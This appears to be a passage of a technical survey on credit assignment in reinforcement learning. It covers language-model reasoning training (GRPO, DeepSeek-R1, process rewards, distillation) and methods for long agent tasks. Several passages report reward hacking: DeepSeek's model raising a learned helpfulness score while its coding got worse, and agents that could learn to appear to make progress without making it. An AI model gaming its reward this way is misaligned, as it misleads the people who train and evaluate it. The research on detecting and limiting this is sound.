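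Q-learning avoids this error in principle, because it calculates values as if the best action will follow. But the lock still opens in only one episode in 13. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% raises the success rate to 95%, but an agent that makes so few mistakes also discovers very little. The active maze has a similar problem. An agent that fetches the clue must make every later move correctly to reach the goal in time, while one that skips it has two steps to spare. Mistakes during exploration therefore make fetching the clue look worse than it is.

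Discounting reduces the noise from later rewards, but it also shrinks the effect of an action whose reward comes late. Suppose an action is followed by 100 random rewards of 1 or −1, as in the umbrella task, and the correct choice earns 2 points more than the wrong one. The table shows how many episodes with each choice an agent needs before the difference in average return is twice its standard error.

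| Discount factor | If the 2 points come at once | If they come after 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.99 | 85 | 640 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 12 billion |

No single discount factor is best for both kinds of action, and most games contain both. Some methods adjust the discount factor during training. Pignatelli and colleagues describe one that learns it together with $\lambda$, the eligibility trace parameter, and another that learns it together with the exploration rate.

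Exploration bonuses that shrink with repeated visits make values harder to learn and can also lead an agent to credit the wrong action. Suppose two doors lead into the same room, where the agent receives a bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$ on its $N$th visit. If it uses the left door for its first ten visits and the right door for visits 91 to 100, the average bonus is 0.50 after the left door and 0.10 after the right. A method that averages returns would rate the left door 0.40 higher only because the agent tried it first. Even if the right door led to 0.2 more in extrinsic reward, the agent would prefer the left. Random network distillation limits this error by estimating the values of extrinsic rewards and bonuses separately.

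A bonus makes the values of actions change during training, but they would change without it too, because an action's value depends on what the agent does afterwards, and the agent's behaviour changes as it learns. Pignatelli and colleagues cite measurements on Atari games in which the gap between the values of different actions changed sharply while the agent's average score stayed the same. DQN reduces the effect of these changes by comparing its estimates with those of an older copy of its network, which it holds fixed for a while.

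Some exploration methods, however, leave the reward unchanged. Bootstrapped DQN is one, and in Osband and colleagues' tests it improved exploration without worsening credit assignment.

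## Language models trained on whether the final answer is right, 2022 to 2026

A language model writes text one *token* (usually a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and draws one according to those probabilities. A model solving a maths problem is a reinforcement learning agent. The state is the problem plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the set of probabilities. The episode ends with the model's answer, and a program gives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise.

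This task is easier than a video game in some respects. Each action adds a token to the text, so the only randomness comes from how the model samples tokens. Trainers usually don't discount rewards, so a late reward keeps its full value. Credit assignment remains hard, because a solution can run to tens of thousands of tokens and the single reward does not show which of them mattered.

### Scoring the answer or scoring the steps

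An *outcome reward* scores only the final result, while a *process reward* scores the steps leading to it. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two on grade-school word problems. In the outcome version, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and trained on those that ended in the right answer. The simplest process version trained the model to imitate worked solutions written by people. The two had similar error rates on final answers, 23.5% for the outcome version and 22.3% for imitation.

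The models differed more in their reasoning. Among solutions with the right answer, 12.4% of those from the best model trained purely on final answers still contained a mistake, compared with 3.8% for a model whose training scored each step. The 12.4% figure is uncertain, since it falls to 2.1% if two raters have to agree on a mistake and rises to 22.8% if one is enough. A reward for the final answer is the same whether a solution is sound or its mistakes cancel out.

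Uesato and colleagues also trained a second model, a *reward model*, to predict after each step whether the final answer would be right. This model is a value function. Using its predictions as the reward, instead of whether the final answer was right, cut the rate of faulty reasoning to 5.5%. Its predictions agreed more with human judgements of the steps than with the final results it was trained on, though this may be true only of simple arithmetic.

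Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI returned to the question in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. People judged 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and a reward model learned to estimate the probability that each step was correct. A solution's score was the product of these probabilities. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of 0.82, and changing one of them to 20% lowers the score to 0.17.

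To test the scores, Lightman and colleagues had a fixed model write many solutions to each problem and kept the one with the highest score. The chosen solution was correct for 78.2% of a sample of competition problems. On 234 questions from recent exams, the step-trained scorer picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a scorer trained on final results and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two scorers had learned from different solutions, so the team ran a smaller comparison in which only the labels differed, and step labels gave better results at every amount of data.

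They did not train the model that wrote the solutions, however. Their experiment shows that step labels produce a better judge, but a judge that ranks finished solutions well can still be a poor reward, because training on its scores would push a model towards whatever kind of solution the judge overrates.

### DeepSeek-R1: sixteen attempts at every question

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that learned to reason without step labels or worked solutions. Training started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had only learned to predict text. Simple rules rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. A program checked each answer by comparing it with the known solution or, for code, by running tests.

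The learning method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a policy gradient that needs no value function. For each question the model writes a group of $G$ solutions, and each solution's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in solution $i$ gets the same advantage $A_i$, so a right answer also reinforces any mistaken steps in the solution. As in PPO, a limit on each update keeps the probabilities from changing too much at once, and a small penalty keeps the policy near a recent version of itself.

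With eight solutions and rewards of 1 or 0, the advantages are:

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The group average is the baseline for that question, so a right answer counts for more on a hard question than on an easy one. A single baseline for all questions would not have this effect.

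PPO would normally need a value model about as large as the policy. This model must predict from half a solution whether the answer will be right, which is difficult when the second half may retract the first. In a test on a smaller model, PPO with $\lambda = 0.95$, a common default, did considerably worse than GRPO, but with $\lambda = 1$ it did nearly as well. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the final result counts for only 0.6% of its full weight in the update for a token 100 places earlier, so the update relies mostly on value estimates. Sutton had found $\lambda = 1$ the worst choice in his random walk, but the value estimates there were easy to learn.

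R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 solutions per question. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. Taking the most common answer from 16 solutions raised accuracy to 86.7%. During training, its solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. The model was not directly rewarded for length or checking, but longer solutions in which it corrected its own errors were right more often, so training made them more common.

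R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the final model, DeepSeek-R1, the team added training on readable examples and an auxiliary reward for the share of words in the intended language. In a separate test on a smaller model, that reward kept the language consistent but made coding slightly worse. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024.

### Why DeepSeek did not reward the steps

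DeepSeek's team had tried process rewards and abandoned them. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check. Models judged steps unreliably, and people could not label enough of them. The team also concluded that a learned scorer inevitably leads to *reward hacking*, in which the policy finds outputs that score well without being good, and that retraining the scorer to counter this would complicate training. They still found such scorers useful for choosing among finished solutions, as Lightman and colleagues had.

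DeepSeek documented reward hacking with a different scorer, which rated whole answers for helpfulness. As training went on, the model's helpfulness score kept rising while its results on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used such scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in its final stage. The example shows that a policy can exploit a learned scorer, but it is not direct evidence about scorers that rate individual steps of an answer.

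One way to avoid the problem is to check steps with a program. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a learned step scorer is opaque and can be gamed, weaknesses that rule-based rewards had removed. In its method, the model builds solutions from operations that each declare the types of their input and output, and a program checks every step against these declarations, so nobody has to label steps. This check catches an operation that returns a name instead of a date, but would miss one that returns the wrong date.

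DeepSeek also failed to reproduce AlphaGo's approach, in which a tree search supplies a training target for every move. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and the team could not train a value model accurate enough to guide the search. *DeepSearch* (2025) later used tree search during training, giving each point in the tree its own advantage based on the results below it. It calls this finer credit essential, but in its own comparison, switching from coarse to fine credit raised the average over six maths benchmarks only from 61.4% to 61.9%, and lowered the score on three of them.

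### Groups that teach nothing

If the solutions in a group are all wrong or all right, each one's reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, all eight attempts in a group fail with probability $0.99^8 \approx 0.92$, so the model learns nothing from the problem about 92% of the time.

| Chance of a right answer | No signal from 8 attempts | No signal from 16 attempts |
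| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 90% | 43% | 19% |
| 99% | 92% | 85% |

The simplest remedy is to drop these groups and draw new questions until the batch is full, as a 2025 variant of GRPO called DAPO does. This keeps every update the same size, but the model still has to write many solutions to hard problems. At a 1% success rate, it writes about 13 groups of eight, or 104 solutions, for each group it can learn from.

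Another remedy is to choose problems of middling difficulty. Self-play does this automatically, but a maths problem stays the same while the model improves, so a program has to keep replacing problems that have become too easy. Sanghwan Bae and colleagues, for example, proposed filtering problems during training by the model's current success rate. The drawback is that a model trained only on problems it solves some of the time never attempts the hardest ones.

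Partial solutions can help a model learn from problems it almost never solves on its own. In 2025, Mohammad Hossein Amani and colleagues proposed showing the model the beginning of a correct solution and letting it write the rest, revealing less as it improves. On the 20-press lock, this would mean giving the agent the first 17 presses. Random play then succeeds in one attempt out of eight on average, and all eight attempts in a group fail only 34% of the time. Once the agent has learned the last three presses, it starts one press earlier, and so on back to the beginning. Go-Explore also started its attempts from places deep in the task, but it found those places itself, whereas this method requires an existing solution.

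### What pretraining does for exploration

A model that chose tokens uniformly at random would never write a correct solution, so it would never be rewarded. Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a large part of the text on the internet, removes most of this obstacle. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right one time in a thousand. DeepSeek's model was right on AIME 15.6% of the time before reinforcement learning began. If every question had been equally hard, only 7% of its groups of 16 answers would have contained no correct answer.

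Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* says that the starting model must have some success, so in a sense it has already found the outcome, and training refines the strategy that leads there. Pretraining gives a language model this initial success, as human games did for AlphaStar.

The quality of the starting model matters a lot. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve their AIME scores, and the models began to repeat themselves as their solutions got longer. The team attributes this to limited capacity, but size cannot be the whole explanation, because the team later succeeded with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for its makers' instruction-tuned version.

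The pretraining text may also have contained examples of the behaviour that reinforcement learning seemed to discover. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the web pages used to train the base model included many answers written by OpenAI's models, as well as a good deal of mathematical reasoning. The experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B was partly a check on this. That model came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, so it could not have learned the new style of long reasoning from the OpenAI model's output.

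### New solutions, or likelier ones?

If the model already succeeds sometimes, training may only be making those successes more frequent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, *pass@k*, counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is right. With a success rate of $p$ per attempt, the chance of that is

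$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. With one attempt at each problem, the average score rises from 10.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each, where one correct attempt counts as solving the problem, the base model scores 96% and the trained model 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version after 128 attempts. The trained models' solutions were also fairly probable under the base models, which suggests that the base models could have produced them. Yue and colleagues concluded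 that current training narrows the range of problems a model can solve, whereas learning from a stronger model's solutions can widen it.

An obvious objection is that the right answers could be lucky guesses. A program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting the answer to a given AIME problem. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 grade-school problems that the base model rarely solved, and for 5 of 6 AIME problems, though six is too few to settle much. The programming results are stronger evidence, because a guess almost never passes a full set of tests.

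A better objection is that making solutions more likely can add up to a new ability. On a task with five parts, each as hard as problem A, the base model would complete all five in one attempt out of 3,125, and would usually fail even with 256 attempts. The trained model would succeed on its first attempt 59% of the time. Nearly any text has some tiny probability under a base model, so whether a solution is "already present" is a matter of degree, and on long tasks its probability determines whether anyone will ever see it.

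Others replied that the training had been too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that its starting model could not solve no matter how many attempts it was given, and the gains grew as training continued. One of the programming models that Yue and colleagues tested had trained for 832 steps. The two results are compatible, since Yue and colleagues had named longer training as a possible way past the limit.

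*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tried to reconcile the two sides using artificial problems, so that the researchers knew exactly what each model had seen in pretraining. Reinforcement learning raised the score at 128 attempts only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were just beyond what the model could already do reliably. On problems the model had already mastered, training only made success more frequent. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that a planned sequence of problems can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. Minsky had recommended a similar approach in 1961.

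The evidence now suggests that answer-only training can produce new abilities but does not do so by default. Policy-gradient training makes successful outputs more likely, and on problems the model already solves, those outputs mostly rely on abilities it already had.

### How much one episode can teach

The same dispute has a more theoretical version. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* notes that people have inferred from how little information a reward contains that reinforcement learning can only bring out behaviour the base model already has. Newell had a similar doubt about learning chess from wins and losses.

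Thinking Machines gives a short proof that policy gradients can learn only a limited amount from each attempt about which answers are right. The update multiplies the advantage by the direction that makes the model's own solution more likely. That direction depends only on the model and what it wrote, so any information about which answers are right must come through the advantage. The advantage is a single number, and if it has two possible values, it carries at most one bit. In one of the company's experiments, 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supplied at most 320,000 bits. That would explain why training about 3 million added parameters worked as well as training all 8 billion in the model.

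*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares this with pretraining, where each token supplies about 3 bits even late in training. The right-or-wrong reward for a 10,000-token solution supplies at most one bit, or 0.0001 bits per token. For an agent that writes a million tokens before it succeeds or fails, the figure is a hundred times lower. The essay hypothesises that models trained this way may become very good at the tasks they practise without improving as broadly as they did in pretraining. It stresses that its figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn.

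There are several objections to counting bits in this way:

- **Rare successes carry more.** *sft v rl* (2025) reports Rishabh Agarwal's point that a success with odds of one in a million should change a model more than a success with odds of one in ten. It carries 20 bits, compared with about 3. GRPO's division by the standard deviation works in this direction, since a lone success among 16 attempts gets an advantage of 3.9. The average per episode still stays below one bit.
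- **The limit comes from the reward, not from reinforcement learning.** Susan Zhang makes this point in the same discussion. Rewards for intermediate steps could supply more information the longer the episode is. Thinking Machines adds that an agent which also learned to predict its surroundings could get much more out of each episode.

Every bit in a final reward concerns the task itself, so even a few bits can be enough to select and combine skills that a model already has. The small number of bits is no reason to think that these combinations can't be new.

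### A teacher that grades every token

*Distillation*, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger one, gives a much denser signal than a reward for the final answer. DeepSeek trained a model with 32 billion parameters to imitate 800,000 samples prepared with DeepSeek-R1. It scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while a model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps scored 47.0%.

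Imitation has a weakness that *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls exposure bias. The student trains only on the teacher's text, so it gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. In *on-policy distillation* the student writes the solution and the teacher grades each token. The reward for token $x_t$ is

$$r_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

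where $x_{<t}$ is the text before it. If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 1%, the reward is −3.9. If the teacher would have given it 60%, the reward is 0.2. Each token has its own reward at once, so the delay disappears and most of the credit assignment problem goes with it.

Thinking Machines Lab shows how this works with a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The student treated the question as arithmetic and gave a wrong number, although the ice would have melted. The teacher gave the heaviest penalties to the words that began the mistaken reasoning. It did not penalise the wrong answer itself, because that answer followed naturally from the text before it. An outcome reward would have penalised every token equally.

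To measure the gain, Thinking Machines Lab trained a model by reinforcement learning on maths problems, then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of its starting model. The copy reached the teacher's level in fewer than 10 steps, compared with 70 for the original training, and the lab estimates that it needed 50 to 100 times less computation. The comparison leaves out the computation needed to find the strategy, which reinforcement learning had to search for and distillation only passed on.

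This denser signal is also a substitute for the real goal. Thinking Machines Lab calls the reward "unhackable", meaning that a high score always goes to text the teacher would probably have written. But the teacher can be wrong, and a student loses reward for using a better method than the teacher's. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog post about a study of the method's failures, reports that grading token by token is surprisingly brittle on long tasks.

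One possible solution is to combine the two signals. LMSYS (2026) describes a training program, Miles, that can add the teacher's grades to the reward for a correct answer or use the grades alone. The first experiment used the grades alone, and the student learned to produce shorter reasoning, like its teacher's, without losing performance. Using both could let the teacher guide individual tokens while still rewarding the student for being right where its teacher was wrong.

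## Dividing one final score among the steps of a long task, 2025 and 2026

A language model working as an agent searches, clicks or edits code over dozens of turns, reading the response each time, and gets one score at the end. Group-relative training (GRPO), which taught models to reason by rewarding correct answers, gives every action in a run the same credit. From 2025, researchers proposed many ways to divide that credit among the turns without human labels. These methods raised success rates a good deal for small models on simulated tasks, but the step scores they rely on are less reliable than those results suggest. In one experiment, a research agent performed worse after training with such a method than before.

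### A mistake in a winning run

If an agent tries twice to buy a blue mug in an online shop and succeeds once, GRPO gives every action in the successful attempt a credit of 1 and every action in the failed attempt a credit of −1.

| Turn | Winning run | Credit | Losing run | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Searches for a blue mug | 1 | Searches for a blue mug | −1 |
| 2 | Opens a bowl | 1 | Opens the blue mug | −1 |
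| 3 | Goes back to the results | 1 | Goes back to the results | −1 |
| 4 | Opens the blue mug | 1 | Opens a grey mug | −1 |
| 5 | Buys it | 1 | Buys it | −1 |

Training makes the mistake of opening the bowl more likely and the correct choice of opening the blue mug on turn 2 less likely. *BLPO* (2026) describes a similar case in which an agent correctly selected the blanket size a customer had asked for, failed the task later, and received negative credit for the selection. Errors like these average out over many runs, but a longer run has more turns whose effects must be separated.

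That example came from WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must buy a product that fits a description, usually within 15 steps. The other standard test is ALFWorld, a simulated home described in text, where the agent does chores such as heating an object and putting it away. An ALFWorld episode can last 50 steps and more than 20,000 tokens.

### Comparing actions taken from the same state

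All the runs in a group begin with the same task in the same state, and they often pass through the same places again. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, used these repetitions to compare actions. Their method, GiGPO, collects every action taken from an identical state, in any run and at any turn, and computes

$$A^{S}(a_t) = \frac{R_t - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

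where $R_t$ is the discounted return from the action onwards, and the mean and standard deviation cover the actions in that collection. It then adds this step credit to the run's GRPO credit.

In the mug example, the agent visits the blue mug's page in both runs. It buys the mug there in the winning run and goes back in the losing one, so the step credits are correctly 1 for buying and −1 for going back. The results page comes up four times. With a discount of 0.95, the returns are 0.86 for clicking the bowl, 0.95 and 0 for the blue mug, and 0 for the grey one. Clicking the bowl was a mistake, but it gets a step credit of 0.90 because the agent recovered. Clicking the blue mug gets 1.10 in the winning run and −1.00 in the losing one. With only two runs, a click's credit under GiGPO still depends mostly on what the agent did afterwards.

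The comparisons improve with more runs. In training with groups of eight runs, using models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, GiGPO's success rate was over 12 percentage points higher than GRPO's on ALFWorld and over 9 points higher on WebShop. Finding the repeated states requires no extra runs or second model, and it added less than 0.002% to the training time. If no state repeats, GiGPO has nothing to compare and effectively assigns credit as GRPO does.

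### Asking the model to judge in hindsight

The original hindsight credit assignment method of 2019 needs a separate network to estimate how probable each action was, given the outcome. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's own language model instead. After a run, the paper's method, HCAPO, adds the successful outcome to the prompt and measures the probability the model then assigns to each action it took. This step requires only a pass over the existing run, without generating new text, and takes about 8.3% of the training time.

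With a 7B-parameter model, HCAPO raised the success rate over GRPO from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld and from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop. The agent also needed fewer steps on WebShop, about 5.8 compared with 7.8 under GRPO. These results are similar to GiGPO's.

The original hindsight ratio divides an action's hindsight probability by its ordinary probability, which is hard to compute for free text. HCAPO instead divides by the average hindsight probability of all the actions in the run, and this can rank the steps differently. Suppose a run has two steps. The model gives the first a probability of 95% whether or not it is shown the outcome, so the original ratio is 1. The second rises from 10% to 40% when the model is shown that the run succeeded, so its original ratio is 4. The average hindsight probability is 67.5%, so HCAPO gives the obvious first step a score of 1.4 and the decisive second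 step 0.6.

HCAPO also gives no credit to a good step in a failed run, because it multiplies the ratio by the discounted final reward, which is 0 for every step of that run.

*Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) checked such scores against direct measurements. Zhang restored ALFWorld to the moment before a step, made the agent take either its original action or one of four alternatives, and had the same 7B model finish the task several times from each. The difference in success rate between the original action and the alternatives estimates how much the original action helped. Within a typical run, an adapted version of HCAPO's score had almost no correlation with the measured ranking of the steps (0.019). Scores from a larger language model acting as a judge correlated weakly with that ranking (0.114).

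The measurements were noisy because that comparison used only three continuations per action. Two independent sets with 16 continuations per action agreed well on the size of the effects (a correlation of 0.74) but much less on their order (0.33). In a second test, Zhang took 30 failed runs, used the scores to choose a step in each, and replaced the action there with the best of four alternatives. The success rate was 8.5 percentage points higher than when the original action was repeated. Choosing the step at random worked nearly as well, and the 3.3-point difference could be due to chance. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from trying alternatives rather than from choosing where to try them.

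Zhang does not conclude that hindsight credit fails in general. A policy gradient can still learn from scores that rank the steps wrongly if the errors act like a baseline and cancel on average, so HCAPO's higher success rates do not prove that it finds the decisive steps.

### Counting success on a map of the runs

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, found a way to compute the hindsight ratio without asking the model. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the chance of eventual success from state $s$. If each action fully determines the next state $s'$, Bayes' rule gives

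$$\frac{h(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)} = \frac{\Phi(s')}{\Phi(s)}$$

An action that raises the chance of success from 20% to 30% has a ratio of 1.5, and nobody needs to estimate a probability for every possible action. The method merges all the runs in a group into one map of states, counts how often the agent took each route, and solves

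$$\hat\Phi(s) = 0.95 \times \text{average of } \hat\Phi(s') \text{ over the actions taken from } s$$

with $\hat\Phi$ fixed at 1 for success and 0 for failure. The credit for a step is $\log\hat\Phi(s') - \log\hat\Phi(s)$, with a floor of 0.01 under each value so that the logarithm stays finite. This is a difference of potentials, as in the shaping theorem of 1999, but the program estimates the potential from the agent's own runs.

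In the mug example, $\hat\Phi$ is 0.41 for the results page, 0.67 for the blue mug's page, 0.39 for the bowl's and 0 for the grey mug's. The clicks on the results page then get these credits:

| Click | GRPO | GiGPO, step credit | GraphHCA, step credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bowl, winning run | 1 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| Blue mug, winning run | 1 | 1.10 | 0.49 |
| Blue mug, losing run | −1 | −1.00 | 0.49 |
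| Grey mug, losing run | −1 | −1.00 | −3.72 |

Both clicks on the blue mug now get the same positive credit, because they lead to the same page and that page's value draws on both runs. But for the update, GraphHCA rescales the credits within each state and then adds the run's GRPO credit. The good click in the losing run is therefore still penalized, though at −0.3 instead of −1.

GraphHCA raised success on ALFWorld from 71.1% to 95.7% with a 1.5B model and from 73.4% to 96.9% with a 7B model. On WebShop, success rose by 17.2 points with the smaller model and 7.0 with the larger. The extra calculation took 0.062% of the running time. Zhu and colleagues also tried valuing each state by its best continuation instead of the average one. This can overrate a state from which only one lucky run succeeded, and success on ALFWorld with the 1.5B model fell from 95.7% to 90.1%.

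The derivation assumes that success depends only on the current state. With a limit of 15 steps, a results page on turn 14 is worth much less than the same page on turn 2, yet the map represents both as the same place. The factor of 0.95 favours shorter routes but does not account for how many turns remain.

### Deciding how far to trust a step's credit

A comparison of actions at a single state uses only a few runs, and most of what happens later does not depend on the action. Suppose an agent chooses equally often between two actions that lead to success 60% and 40% of the time. The choice explains only 4% of the variance in the results. In *AdaStep*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore shrink each step's credit according to the share of variance that the action explains. They report consistent improvements with three models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated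 science tasks.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the model's uncertainty for the same decision. Its method, GACA, computes how improbable the model found its own response at each step and divides by the average for the run. The resulting score $c_t$ sets the balance between the run's credit $A^E$ and GiGPO's step credit $A^S$:

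$$A_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,A^{E}_t + \lambda_t\,A^{S}_t, \qquad \lambda_t = \min(0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\; 1)$$

A step of average uncertainty gets 75% of its credit from the local comparison, and a step twice as uncertain gets all of its credit from that comparison. The rationale is that an uncertain model tries different actions, whose results can then be compared. Fresh samples from 64 states supported this, as two responses led to different actions 18% of the time at the more uncertain states and 10% of the time at the others.

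GACA's most useful result is a set of controls on ALFWorld at 1.5B:

| Credit | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Run only | 85.9% |
| Step only | 84.6% |
| Best fixed mixture (half and half) | 93.1% |
| GACA's weights, shuffled among the steps of each run | 88.5% |
| GACA | 96.9% |

Step credit alone was no better than spreading the result evenly. Combining the two worked much better, which fits the idea that step comparisons are informative but noisy. However, each model was trained only once and the figures come from its best checkpoint, so luck may explain part of the smaller gaps. GACA's calculation took 0.09 seconds of a 372-second iteration.

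### Letting the agent cite its evidence

An agent that researches a question on the web may never see the same page twice in the same circumstances. It also reads more than fits in its context window, so some systems have it summarise its progress and continue from the summary. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, has the agent cite in each summary the earlier turns that supplied important evidence. These citations determine which turns get more credit.

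Left alone, an agent could cite everything. The program therefore matches similar turns across the runs of a group and multiplies the credit of each cited turn by a weight:

- In a winning run, a cited turn gets extra credit. It gets more if at least two winning runs and no losing run cite a matching turn, and none if a losing run cites one too.
- In a losing run, a cited turn gets a larger penalty if at least two losing runs and no winning run cite a matching turn.

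The main test was BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions require many searches through a fixed collection of documents. Self-Credit reached 40.6% accuracy with an 8B model and 47.0% with a 32B model, compared with 27.7% and 33.3% for GRPO. Part of that gain came from the summaries, since a method that used them but gave every turn equal credit reached 32.1% and 36.9%. With randomly chosen citations, Self-Credit fell to 32.5% and 38.6%, so the choice of turns also mattered. The test had only 83 questions, so each one was worth 1.2 percentage points.

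The rescaling reuses existing runs, but the trained agent takes more turns. With 8B parameters, it took 38 turns per question, compared with 11 for the agent trained with GRPO.

### Tracing the final check

When a program decides whether a run succeeded, it usually checks several facts. For the mug, it might check the type of product, the colour, the price and whether the agent completed the purchase. GRPO uses only the verdict. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VICT*, use the separate checks as well. Their method works in four steps:

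1. An engineer writes an adapter that splits the checking program into its separate conditions and confirms that together they give the original verdict.
2. After a run, the program records which action satisfied, violated or revealed the facts behind each condition.
3. It finds a small set of conditions that account for the verdict, by calculating how the score would change if they had come out differently.
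4. It adds a limited correction to the credit of the actions linked to those conditions, and leaves the credit alone if the link is unclear.

In the losing mug run, the method would trace the failed colour check to buying the grey mug and penalise that step further.

With a 7B model, VICT scored 93.7% on ALFWorld and 83.6% on WebShop, 16.1 and 17.5 points higher than GRPO. Training took 11.9% to 16.7% longer, and each adapter required 118 to 238 lines of code and 6.5 to 11.5 hours of work. When Li and colleagues attached the conditions to randomly chosen actions, the scores fell to 79.4% and 67.3%, which erased nearly all of the gain. This is the strongest evidence for any of these methods that credit helps because it is assigned to the right steps.

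Unlike the competing methods, VICT also receives information about which conditions failed. Simply rewarding each satisfied condition already reached 88.6% and 78.2%, about two thirds of the full gain. VICT cannot work where the verdict comes from a person or from another language model that gives no separate, checkable reasons.

### Learned step scorers

Other methods train or borrow a model to score each step. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) trains a critic to predict from each point in a run whether the agent will succeed, and gives its predictions less weight where they seem unreliable. The critic brings back the value function that GRPO had dropped. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) uses a separate model to score each step by how much progress it made, so repeated or useless steps score low. Training depends on that model throughout and stops if the connection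 fails. TRACE, described in *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (2026), bases its rewards on the probability that a fixed model assigns to the known right answer.

The agent can also score itself. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-Guide, a method in which the agent writes a short assessment of its progress before every action. During part of training, a positive assessment adds 0.1 to the run's reward and a negative one subtracts 0.1. With a 7B model, success rose from 83.6% to 95.3% on ALFWorld and from 65.6% to 80.5% on WebShop.

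Most of that gain came from writing the assessments, which gave 92.2% and 76.6% even without rewarding them. The rewards do not really divide credit among steps, because the program adds them up and spreads the total over the whole run. They could also outweigh the task reward, since an agent that approved of itself at each of 50 steps would collect 5, compared with 1 for success. The designers therefore phased the rewards in only after the agent had practised its assessments, and phased them out before the end of training.

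When every run in a group fails, a step scorer can still score one failed run above another, unlike methods that rely on the final result. GRPO's credits are then all zero, and so are the corrections that GiGPO, HCAPO, GraphHCA, Self-Credit and VICT derive from the result. *TRCA* (2026) addresses this case without a learned scorer by grading the environment's response to each step, including whether the action was invalid. Such scores are auxiliary rewards for apparent progress, with the usual risk that the agent learns to appear to make progress without actually making it.

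### Can the gains be compared?

These are the published success rates with the same 7B model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The GiGPO figures are the ones that the GACA study quotes.

| Method | ALFWorld, GRPO → method | WebShop, GRPO → method | Extra cost in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GiGPO | 77.6 → 90.8 | 66.1 → 75.2 | Under 0.002% of time |
| HCAPO | 77.6 → 91.4 | 66.1 → 73.8 | 8.3% of time |
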